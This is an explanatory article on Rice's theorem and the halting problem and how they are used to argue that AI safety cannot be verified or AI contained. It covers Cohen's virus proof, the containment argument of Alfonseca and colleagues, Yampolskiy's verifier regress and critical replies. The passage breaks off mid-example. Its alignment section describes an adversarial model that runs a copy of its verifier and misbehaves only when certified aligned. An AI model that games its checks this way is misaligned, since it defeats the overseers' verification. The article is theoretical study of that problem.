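# Rice's Theorem and Undecidability Arguments Against Verifying the Safety of AI Systems

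## The halting problem, Rice's theorem and what "undecidable" means

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. It concerns questions about what computer programs do when they run, such as whether a program ever prints a certain word or returns an even number on every input. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always return the right answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. The theorem generalises an earlier result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Some authors now use both results to argue that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system. Whether such an argument works depends a good deal on the exact wording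 of the theorems, including words such as "arbitrary" and "always".

### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a finite text of instructions. Proving anything about all programs requires a fixed model of the machine that runs them, and the usual choice is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square. It then uses that symbol and its current state to look up what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next in a finite table of rules, which is its program. In modern versions the machine stops when it reaches a special halting state.

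The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes two idealisations in this model, an infinite tape and unlimited time for computation. They make impossibility results strong, since a task that is impossible with unlimited memory and time is also impossible on every real computer. But they also enlarge the set of programs to be judged, because those programs run on the unlimited machine too.

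According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure we would call an algorithm. Nobody can prove this, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample. A language or device is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given unbounded time and memory. Python, Java and C are all Turing-complete. Kalhauge points out in *Introduction*, the opening text of a Danish university course on program analysis, that PowerPoint is too.

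A program is a finite text, so one program can be the input to another. Turing used this to construct a universal machine. Like a software interpreter, it takes the text of any program and an input, and simulates the program on that input step by step.

### Deciding and confirming

Computability theory deals with yes-no questions that cover infinitely many cases, such as "is the number n prime?" A question of this kind is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every case, and undecidable if no algorithm does. It meets the weaker condition of being semi-decidable if some algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" case but may run forever on "no" cases. Pérez-Acle (2026) calls such questions "confirmable" in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

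Semi-decidability can also be described using certificates, which is often more convenient. A certificate is finite evidence that a simple algorithm can check to confirm that a property holds. Pérez-Acle shows that a question is semi-decidable exactly when every "yes" case, and no "no" case, has a certificate. For "this program halts", the certificate can be a number of steps, and one checks it by running the program for that many steps. This check always ends, but the search for a certificate may not, because if the program never halts, there is always a larger number to try.

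A verifier is an algorithm that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict on whether the system has a given property.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

Suppose somebody offers an algorithm H that takes a program and an input, always stops, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". With H as a subroutine, one can write a new program D, whose input is the text of some program p:

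1. Run H on the question whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", enter an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

If H is a program, so is D, and D can take its own text as input. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such H exists.

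The computer scientist Strachey (1965) gave a version of this proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, using a three-line routine. He wrote that Turing had once explained a proof to him, but that he had forgotten the details and come to suspect that it must be complicated.

The proof assumes only that H is an algorithm, so it applies even if H is enormous, was produced by machine learning, or analyses code far better than any person. The proof is also constructive, meaning that for any candidate H it produces a particular program on which H gives a wrong answer or none. The proof is beyond reasonable doubt. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check it for programs in a form of Lisp rather than for Turing machines.

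Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the familiar self-referential proof there. Turing's machines ran forever by design, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. The proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove other problems undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu regard this printing problem as almost identical to halting, and they think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

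Halting is undecidable but semi-decidable, because running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. Whether a program runs forever is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate steps of the two confirming algorithms, and one of them would eventually succeed, which would decide halting. Hamkins and Nenu note that some endless runs are easy to recognise, because a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration will repeat itself forever. The hard cases are programs that keep reaching new configurations without ever stopping.

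### Rice's theorem and its proof

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. If two programs halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs for them, either both have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs in a Turing-complete language is undecidable.

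"Has under 100 lines" is a syntactic property rather than a semantic one, because it depends on the program's text. Padding a short program with a hundred lines that do nothing removes the property without changing the program's behaviour. An algorithm can decide this property by counting lines. "Adds one to its input" is a semantic property, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses it as the introductory example: infinitely many programs compute n + 1, and no algorithm can sort them from the rest.

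The proof is a reduction, a mechanical translation of one problem into another such that solving the second would solve the first. Here it translates halting into the property in question. Call the property P, and let "the silent program" be one that loops forever on every input. Assume for the moment that the silent program lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program A has it. Given any machine M and input w, write a program T that does the following with its own input x:

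1. Run M on w and throw away the result.
2. Run A on x and return its output.

If M halts on w, then T gets past the first step and computes exactly what A computes, so T has P. If M never halts on w, then T never gets past the first step, behaves like the silent program on every input, and lacks P. Given a decider for P, we could therefore find out whether M halts on w by writing T down, without running it, and giving its text to the decider. No algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so no decider for P exists.

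If the silent program has P, the same argument applies to the property "lacks P". The result carries over to P because swapping the answers of a decider for either property gives a decider for the other.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a proof that avoids this split into cases. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. For each equation, Brossard writes two programs. If the equation has a solution, one behaves like a program with P and the other like a program without it. If the equation has no solution, both run forever. A decider for P would give the two programs different answers if the equation has a solution and the same answer if it doesn't, so comparing the answers would settle whether a solution exists. A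 proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, has confirmed the argument. None of the programs in the proof refers to itself, so self-referential programs are not the only source of undecidability. The proof still relies on self-reference indirectly, because Brossard takes the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem as an axiom, and the standard proof of that result codes Turing machines into equations.

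Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, phrased the result in terms of sets of numbers that a program can list. No general method can extract any information at all about such a set from only a program that lists it. Rice added a qualification that later users of the theorem sometimes omit: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." He also proved that there is still no general method when the listing programs are restricted to those that return a value on every input. Each run then ends, but there are infinitely many inputs, so a number that has not yet appeared in the list may appear later.

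### An example: never printing the password

Take the requirement that a program never prints a certain password. The silent program meets it, so the proof runs through the opposite property, "prints the password at some point". Given M and w, write a program that does this:

1. Simulate M on w, suppressing everything M would print.
2. If the simulation halts, print the password.

This program prints the password if M halts on w and prints nothing if M does not. A verifier that could always determine whether a program ever prints the password would therefore solve the halting problem. The first step suppresses M's output because M might otherwise print the password itself, even if it never halts.

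The textbook version of Rice's theorem covers only what a program returns when it halts, but a program could print the password and then run forever. Pérez-Acle therefore defines behaviour as the sequence of visible actions a program performs on each input, and the same reduction still works. A more direct proof is also available, because the example is Turing's printing problem with a password in place of a symbol. Hamkins and Nenu give a diagonal proof for the printing problem, using a program that takes the text of a program p, applies the supposed decider to check whether p prints the symbol when run on its own text, and prints the symbol only if the answer is no.

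### Violations can be confirmed, compliance cannot

"Never prints the password" is a safety property in the formal sense, meaning a requirement that a specific bad event never happens. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety". If a program violates such a requirement, running it long enough will reveal the violation, and the number of steps up to the bad event is a certificate that anyone can check. But no finite run can show that a program complies, because the bad event might come at the next step.

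The mathematical result is stronger than the familiar remark that testing can never be exhaustive. Compliance is not semi-decidable, by the same alternation argument as for halting. Violation is semi-decidable, so if compliance were too, alternating between the two procedures would decide whether any given program complies, which is impossible. It follows that no single system of finite, machine-checkable evidence, including formal proofs, can certify every compliant program and no violating one. Many individual programs do have proofs of compliance, and a program that prints "hello" and stops has a very short one.

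Some requirements are even harder to check, because neither compliance nor violation is semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle proves this for "eventually answers every request", with requests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, using two programs. On request n, the first program simulates M on w for n steps, loops forever if the simulation has halted by then, and otherwise answers. It answers every request exactly when M never halts on w, so confirming compliance would confirm non-halting. The second program ignores the request, simulates M on w and answers only if the simulation halts. It violates the requirement exactly when M never halts on w, so confirming a violation would also confirm non-halting. In practice, a customer still waiting for an answer has no proof that it will never come.

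The Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, explains the pattern. Under the theorem, a semantic property is semi-decidable if and only if an algorithm can generate a list of finite pieces of behaviour such that a program has the property exactly when it displays at least one of them. A finite observation is therefore enough to confirm that a program has the property. In 1953 Rice proved that every such list defines a semi-decidable property, and he conjectured that every semi-decidable semantic property can be defined this way.

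"Prints the password at some point" passes this test, because a finite record of a run that contains the password is enough to establish it, whatever the program does afterwards. "Never prints the password" fails. A program that prints nothing has this property, but every other program displays at least as much as it does, so any finite record that established the property for the silent program would establish it for every program, including those that print the password. Pérez-Acle generalises this to any requirement about visible behaviour that some programs meet and others do not. If a program that does nothing meets the requirement, compliance is not semi-decidable; if it does not, violation is not semi-decidable.

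### Sound, complete and tractable verifiers

*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) models a verifier as an algorithm that always stops and outputs either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property, although it can be either one alone.

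A verifier could run each program for a thousand steps and certify it if the password has not appeared. This verifier is complete because it certifies every program that never prints the password. But it also certifies a program that counts to a million and then prints the password, so it is not sound.

Suppose instead that a verifier certifies a program only if its text contains no print instruction. This verifier is sound, provided that there is no other way to print, but it is badly incomplete because it fails to certify the program that prints "hello". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since, as Cousot and colleagues observe, a verifier that always outputs "don't know" is sound. Knowing that a tool is sound is therefore of little use without knowing how many useful programs it certifies.

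A verifier can also be sound and complete but too slow to use. A program that takes no input and uses at most m bits of memory, counting the record of which instruction comes next, has at most 2^m configurations. After 2^m steps it must have halted or repeated a configuration, and if it has repeated one, it loops forever. A verifier for these programs can therefore run each one for 2^m steps and certify it if the password has not appeared. This verifier makes no mistakes and always stops. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, because the family no longer contains every program. But for m = 100 it needs more than 10^30 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, and this method far exceeds that bound.

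According to course notes from the University of Oregon, no analysis can be automatic, exact and guaranteed to terminate, but an analysis can have any two of these properties. If it isn't automatic, a person has to help find the proof, so it works only for programs where someone succeeds.

Kalhauge warns that "sound" and "complete" swap meanings between communities. A verifier that certifies only correct programs is sound, but the same verifier is called complete when it is viewed as a bug-finding tool, because it misses no bugs. Below, both words refer to certifying that a system has a property.

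### One algorithm, infinitely many programs

A problem is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of its infinitely many cases correctly. The term therefore doesn't apply to the question of whether one particular program ever prints the password. The answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct. Similarly, for any finite collection of programs, an algorithm could look up the correct answers in a table. People may not know which table is correct, but that doesn't make the problem undecidable.

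An example from Pérez-Acle can be adapted to the password. A program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and prints the password if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It complies exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an open problem, with no known counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so nobody can yet certify this short, readable program, though a proof of the conjecture would make that possible.

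The theorems establish that every algorithm fails on some program. Which program depends on the algorithm, and no single program makes every algorithm fail. For a sound verifier, one can write the program down. Given a sound verifier for "never prints the password", one can write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text and prints the password if the verifier certifies it. (A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that programs can obtain their own text.) A sound verifier cannot certify this program, since certification would make it print the password. The program therefore never prints the password, so it is compliant, but the verifier fails to certify it. Pérez-Acle shows that it need be only a fixed amount longer than the verifier. Adding the program to the verifier as a special case gives a slightly longer sound verifier, which fails to certify a different program built in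 the same way.

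## How the published arguments run, step by step

Researchers applied undecidability to computer security decades before anyone applied it to AI safety. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an American electrical engineer, proved that no program can recognise every computer virus. Several later proofs about AI have the same structure.

### Detecting every computer virus

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The definition does not require malice. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a virus that asks for permission and then compresses files to save disk space. Cohen adds that a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

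Suppose somebody offers a procedure D that takes the text of any program and always correctly answers whether it is a virus. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, wrote a program named "contradictory-virus" that does the following:

1. Run D on the program's own text.
2. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.
3. If D answers "virus", infect nothing.

D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists, by the same reasoning as in the halting proof.

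Cohen thought that watching a program's behaviour would not help either. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate software, so a behavioural detector has to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. A compiler, for example, infects other programs only when it receives certain inputs. Identifying the dangerous inputs requires recognising a virus from its text, which Cohen had just proved undecidable. His argument concerns telling good modifications from bad ones, not detecting that a modification is taking place.

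Cohen still thought some defence was possible. Any particular virus can be detected. His sample virus writes 1234567 as the first line of each infected file, so a modified "run" command can refuse files that begin that way. An attacker can then switch to 123456. Cohen also suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. In his 1987 paper, he also considered restricting the computer system. A virus cannot spread between users who share nothing, and it cannot infect a system that never treats incoming information as a program. Limiting how far shared information can travel would also contain a virus, and he thought only this last option was practical. Accepting errors and restricting the system both come up again in the AI literature.

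### Predicting whether a program will harm people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016) gives the best-known version of the argument as applied to AI. The term "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper models a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D).

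The journal version asks the reader to imagine that experts have sealed such a machine off perfectly and can test it before deciding whether to release it. Could they be sure of reaching the right verdict? The paper splits this "containment problem" into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It disables R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.

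On this definition, containment means blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. A Control function that blocked everything would protect people but would not count as a solution. A working Control function could also be used as a Harm function, since the runs it blocked would be exactly the harmful ones. The proof can therefore focus on Harm.

It uses a program named HaltHarm, whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine:

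1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HaltHarm first runs T on I, which is harmless in itself because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. It then calls HarmHumans(), an explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. If Harm existed, running it on HaltHarm with the input (T, I) would determine whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so the harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1 of the paper).

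This is the password program of the previous section with harm in place of printing. Unlike Rice's theorem, which concerns a program's behaviour across all inputs, the proof requires Harm to evaluate only one run on one input. It also needs only one program, HaltHarm, because the infinitely many cases come from the pairs (T, I) that HaltHarm may receive. The result therefore depends on an unlimited supply of inputs, and would hold even if HaltHarm were the only dangerous program.

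Alfonseca and colleagues also state that any solution must simulate R on D in isolation, since finding the answer must not hurt anyone. In their abstract, they give the impossibility of such simulations as the reason containment fails. The proof doesn't need this claim, because it rules out a perfect Harm function that works by any method, including one that only reads the code.

### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

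Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs and does not mention intelligence. To connect the two, the paper introduces Assumption 2, which has three parts:

- R can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so any other machine.
- D can be any input that a universal machine can process.
- The language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people in finite time.

Alfonseca and colleagues justify this step by saying that both the program and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex", in line with Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. They then treat a superintelligent machine as including all Turing machines, citing Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. They conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves it.

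Only Assumption 2 is specific to AI. It gives R the ability to simulate any machine and a way to do harm. HaltHarm combines these in a particular order. The paper interprets the corollary to mean only that no single algorithm can solve every instance, and its glossary notes that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the result for arbitrary programs but denies that it rules out useful safety work.

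Directly after Corollary 3, the 2021 version has a paragraph that is not in the preprint. According to this paragraph, people make progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. For containment, the best case would then be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is a much weaker claim than the paper's title. A procedure that misjudged one machine in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem, although the theorem gives no reason to expect that anyone can build one.

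Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification, but they argue that the available techniques work only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. They mention train scheduling as an application. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a judgement about what a useful machine would have to look like, and since it is not part of Theorem 1, a reader can accept the theorem and still dispute it.

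The paper also applies Rice's theorem to whether a machine is intelligent. It states the theorem as covering "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, gives "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples, and concludes that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This statement omits the word "semantic", so taken literally it would also cover syntactic properties, such as having fewer than 100 states. The omission does not affect Theorem 1, whose proof does not use Rice's theorem. But it matters for the two examples, because the theorem applies to them only if harm and superintelligence depend solely on what a program computes.

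Alfonseca and colleagues are also more cautious in their closing discussion than in their title. They note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees, yet are confident, for practical purposes, that launching a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They write that computability theory cannot determine whether the same confidence could extend to a superintelligence. In their view, it establishes only a limit on using one AI to guarantee that another poses zero catastrophic risk.

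### Comparing every output with a judge

Theorem 1 leaves "harm" undefined, apart from stipulating that HarmHumans() causes it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) replaces harm with any criterion that a computer can apply. It uses two terms from earlier AI safety research. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of whether a model pursues the objective its developers specified. The argument assumes that outer alignment is solved and concerns inner alignment.

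In this setup, a model M turns an input i into an output o. A judge J takes both and returns True if o is an acceptable response to i. The judge must accept at least one output for every input and reject at least one output for some input. A verifier V receives the code of both M and J and must determine whether J would accept M's output on every possible input.

To defeat V, Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial model M′ that contains a copy of V. On receiving an input, M′ runs V on J's code and on its own code:

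1. If V returns "aligned", M′ gives an output that J rejects, on at least one input where such an output exists.
2. If V returns "misaligned", M′ gives an acceptable output on every input.

The second branch is always possible because J accepts at least one output for every input, so M′ can try outputs one after another until J accepts one. V is therefore wrong about M′ whichever answer it gives. The argument has the same structure as Cohen's contradictory virus, with "gives a rejected output" in place of "infects another program".

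The paper also sketches a reduction from the halting problem, following the proof of Rice's theorem given earlier. The reduction constructs a model that behaves acceptably if a simulated machine halts and never answers otherwise. This works if a model that never answers counts as misaligned. If such a model counted as aligned, the reduction would have to use the opposite property. Melo and colleagues describe the formal proof as little more than a restatement of Rice's theorem.

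Their version is more general than Theorem 1 because it works for every judge that meets the two conditions and does not require assuming a special harmful operation. It is also more demanding, because the verifier has to certify a model's behaviour on all inputs, whereas Harm had to assess one run at a time.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the journal version of the paper, singles out "arbitrary" as the key word in the undecidability result. Because no general test can establish alignment for an arbitrary model after it has been trained, the paper recommends building alignment into a system's architecture, a conclusion quite different from "cannot be contained".

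### Who checks the checker?

Another line of argument starts from doubts about the verifier itself. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, uses "verifier" more broadly than the definition given earlier, for anything that checks a proof step by step. It may be a mathematician, the mathematical community or a computer program. A formal correspondence between proofs and programs allows him to treat software verification as a special case of proof checking. His central argument is a regress:

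1. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it.
2. That verifier may be faulty, so it needs checking as well.
3. The second verifier needs a third, and so on without end.
4. In practice the chain usually stops at a human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify with current technology.
5. More checking therefore makes an error less likely, but never brings the probability of correctness to 100%.

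A verifier that checks itself does not stop the regress, because a bug might make it wrongly approve itself. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully verify a verifier, and he extends this conclusion to AI because an AI system can serve as a verifier. He calls AI "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

Rice's theorem appears only once in Yampolskiy's argument, in a list of further obstacles that includes hardware failures, extremely long proofs and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. On undecidability in AI, Yampolskiy quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who expect many of the decision problems behind the formal verification of AI-based systems to be undecidable, and David Jilk, who writes that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms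 to a given set of rules.

Unlike the proofs above, the regress needs no Turing-complete machine and no infinite family of programs, so considering only simple systems does not avoid it. It applies even to a pocket calculator and to the proof of Rice's theorem. Its conclusion is weaker than theirs, however, because it rules out only complete certainty. Yampolskiy jokes at the end that his own argument is probably correct but not guaranteed to be, and he accepts that probabilistic methods should be able to provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for.

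Any reason to treat AI as a special case has to come from elsewhere in the paper. Yampolskiy suggests that capability trades off against control, so a more capable agent is less likely to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. He compares this with the trade-offs between position and momentum in quantum mechanics and between consistency and completeness in logic. Those two are theorems, but he offers no proof of the trade-off between capability and control. The paper appeared in a physics journal the following year as *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques* (2017).

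Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) later gave unverifiability a different basis from the regress. Their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorts dozens of impossibility results by mechanism, with "deduction" as the category for limits on what anyone can prove or compute. It describes unverifiability in nearly the same words as the 2016 paper but calls it a corollary of Rice's theorem. It does the same for the uncontainability result of Alfonseca and colleagues, who had reduced halting to harm directly. A result that rests on Rice's theorem holds only for semantic properties and for a class of programs broad enough for the theorem's proof. The regress has neither limitation, so anyone who cites "unverifiability" needs to make clear which argument they mean.

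The survey marks uncontainability as proven, but not unexplainability, the claim that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. It says the proof that humans cannot control a superior intelligence holds only under "degenerate conditions", and that the same proof would apply to controlling a human being, or oneself.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI system 100% safe, both because deductive systems have limits and because AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. The second reason has nothing to do with computability, since even a perfect verifier's description of the world might be wrong. They write that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but leave open how strong such a guarantee would have to be.

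### Claims that go beyond Rice's theorem

Remmelt Ellen, who works in AI safety, and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that even probabilistic guarantees of safety are impossible for general AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry contrasts general AI with narrow AI, which responds only within a particular domain. According to TubeGraph, a website with machine-written summaries of his interviews, he holds that Rice's theorem makes it fundamentally unknowable whether an AI system will be aligned with human interests. He adds that often people cannot even tell whether a system would be "10 percent aligned" over ten minutes without running it, and by then they have already taken the risk.

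Rice's theorem does not cover the ten-minute case. A program runs for only a finite number of steps in ten minutes, so simulating those steps will always show what it does on a given input. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which inputs the program will receive. This is a serious prediction problem, but no undecidability theorem establishes it.

As TubeGraph summarises Landry's broader argument, reliable control would require always knowing all the system's inputs, modelling its internal processes, predicting its outputs, comparing those outputs with a safety standard and constraining its behaviour. Landry holds that none of these five things is always possible. Rice's theorem bears mainly on predicting and comparing. For the other three, he appeals to physics, including quantum uncertainty, relativity's limits on observation, and chaos, in which tiny unmeasured differences grow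 into large ones.

Ellen describes control as a feedback loop with similar steps. He concludes that nobody can soundly guarantee that the long-term probability of human extinction from general AI stays below any reasonable level. This contradicts Brcic and Yampolskiy. Rice's theorem cannot settle the disagreement because it rules out only algorithms that are right every time, so Ellen's conclusion has to rest on the claims about physics and feedback. He and Landry also argue that self-sufficient machinery would eventually change the planet in ways that kill all humans, but that argument is about evolutionary selection, not verification.

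*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also centres on unpredictability. It uses Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Even if that is right, unpredictable behaviour need not be unsafe. For example, we can be sure that a program with no means of printing will never print the password, even if nobody can tell whether it will ever halt.

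### Worst cases and general guarantees

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues to support the claim that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. Strictly, their theorem concerns predicting an entire run from the program and its input, which is harder than noticing a harmful action as a system attempts it, though Großmann describes the theorem as being about decisions "at runtime". For verification before deployment, he relies on other work, including a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal that derives undecidability for Turing-complete architectures.

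Großmann concedes more than many who used these arguments before him. He calls the results on verification "general worst-case results" and accepts that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. He adds that small failure rates matter at scale. At one failure per million uses, for example, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

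The point about scale is sound, but it concerns rare situations that one deployed system may meet. The worst cases in the undecidability proofs are mostly programs that somebody could write to defeat a particular verifier. A company certifying its own system has to cover the unusual inputs that system might receive, but it does not need a verifier that also works for Cohen's contradictory virus or the adversarial model of Melo and colleagues. Großmann's defence is therefore stronger against someone who promises a general procedure for certifying AI systems than against someone who promises a proof about one system.

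### Four things an argument has to fix

To apply an undecidability theorem to AI, an argument has to specify four things, and the conclusion may fail if any of them changes:

1. **The class of programs.** The proofs work by constructing a program that defeats the verifier, so the class has to contain that program. If developers agree to run only programs from a narrower class, the troublesome one may fall outside it.
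2. **The property.** Infecting other files, calling HarmHumans() and producing an output that J rejects are all exact. "Safe" and "aligned" are not, and no theorem applies to them until somebody supplies a specification. If the argument relies on Rice's theorem, the property must also be semantic and non-trivial.
3. **The range of inputs.** Harm has to judge one input at a time, while the verifier of Melo and colleagues has to cover all of them. The size of the range matters too. HaltHarm must be able to receive every pair (T, I). If it accepted only inputs up to a fixed length, there would be finitely many cases, and the problem would be decidable.
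4. **The verdict demanded.** The theorems exclude an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no. They do not exclude one that sometimes returns "don't know", and they do not exclude one that is occasionally wrong.

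## Checking which programs and which properties the theorem covers

An undecidability theorem is about infinitely many cases, so proving that no verifier works for all programs does not by itself show that nobody can verify the one AI system someone is deciding whether to release. Much of the press coverage overlooked this when the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2021. CSER, which published its reply that February, said many popular summaries portrayed the paper as ruling out complex AI without unintended consequences.

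### The reply from Cambridge

CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. Engineers reason about particular programs every day, and they can write code in a way that makes the reasoning easier. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

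Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, as CSER acknowledges, so they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that engineers could build the machine to run only some programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system able to solve them would presumably run routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also discusses Turing's comparison of a person with a universal machine. People could work through any program by hand, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do, and hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle.

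This refutes the headlines, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from the theorem, because what a system runs depends partly on who gives it work. Pérez-Acle starts from AI assistants that write small programs and submit them for execution. If users can paste in a script and ask the assistant to run it, those users choose the subroutines. An AI doesn't have to run arbitrary code, but some developers want theirs to be able to.

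The word "particular" is also ambiguous. HaltHarm, the very short program at the centre of the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, is a particular program, yet no algorithm can predict for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Can anyone verify it?" may mean any of the following:

1. Is there one verifier that gives the right answer about every program?
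2. Is this one program safe on every input it could receive?
3. For this one program, is there a verifier that gives the right answer about each separate input?

Rice's theorem and the arguments of Cohen and of Melo and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide the property in question for every program. It doesn't follow that a particular program can't be verified.

The claim that a particular program is safe on every input is a single mathematical statement, so it cannot be undecidable in the sense used here. It may still be independent of a given set of axioms, such as ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation. This means that it can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

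If a program violates a safety property, in the formal sense, it does so on some input after a finite number of steps. Checking those steps is a finite calculation that even weak axioms can reproduce, so such axioms can refute any false claim of safety. A claim of safety that is independent of them must therefore be true, even though they cannot prove it. This reasoning fails for a requirement such as "eventually answers every request", because no finite number of steps can show a violation.

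A program can list everything that follows from ZFC, one proof after another, and do something forbidden if it ever reaches a contradiction. Mathematicians generally expect that it never will. But if ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the program safe. If ZFC is inconsistent, it can prove the program safe, but the program is not safe. Programmers have built such a program as a Turing machine with fewer than 1,000 states. Adding the consistency of ZFC as an axiom makes the safety proof trivial, though anyone who doubted the program's safety would presumably doubt that axiom too.

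Whether a verifier can judge a given program on every input depends on the program. This is easy for the program that prints "I am not dangerous", because it ignores its input, but impossible for HaltHarm. An interpreter shows why they differ.

### An interpreter with and without the forbidden instruction

An interpreter is a program that reads the text of another program and carries it out. Suppose the language it reads has instructions for arithmetic, memory and jumps, which are enough to make it Turing-complete, and one further instruction, OPEN, which opens a safe. (Opening a safe is Pérez-Acle's example of a forbidden operation. It works better here than printing a password, because a program that can print at all might put the password together letter by letter.) The interpreter repeats a short loop:

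1. Read the next instruction of the input program.
2. Find that instruction in a fixed list of cases.
3. Do what the case specifies, then go back to step 1.

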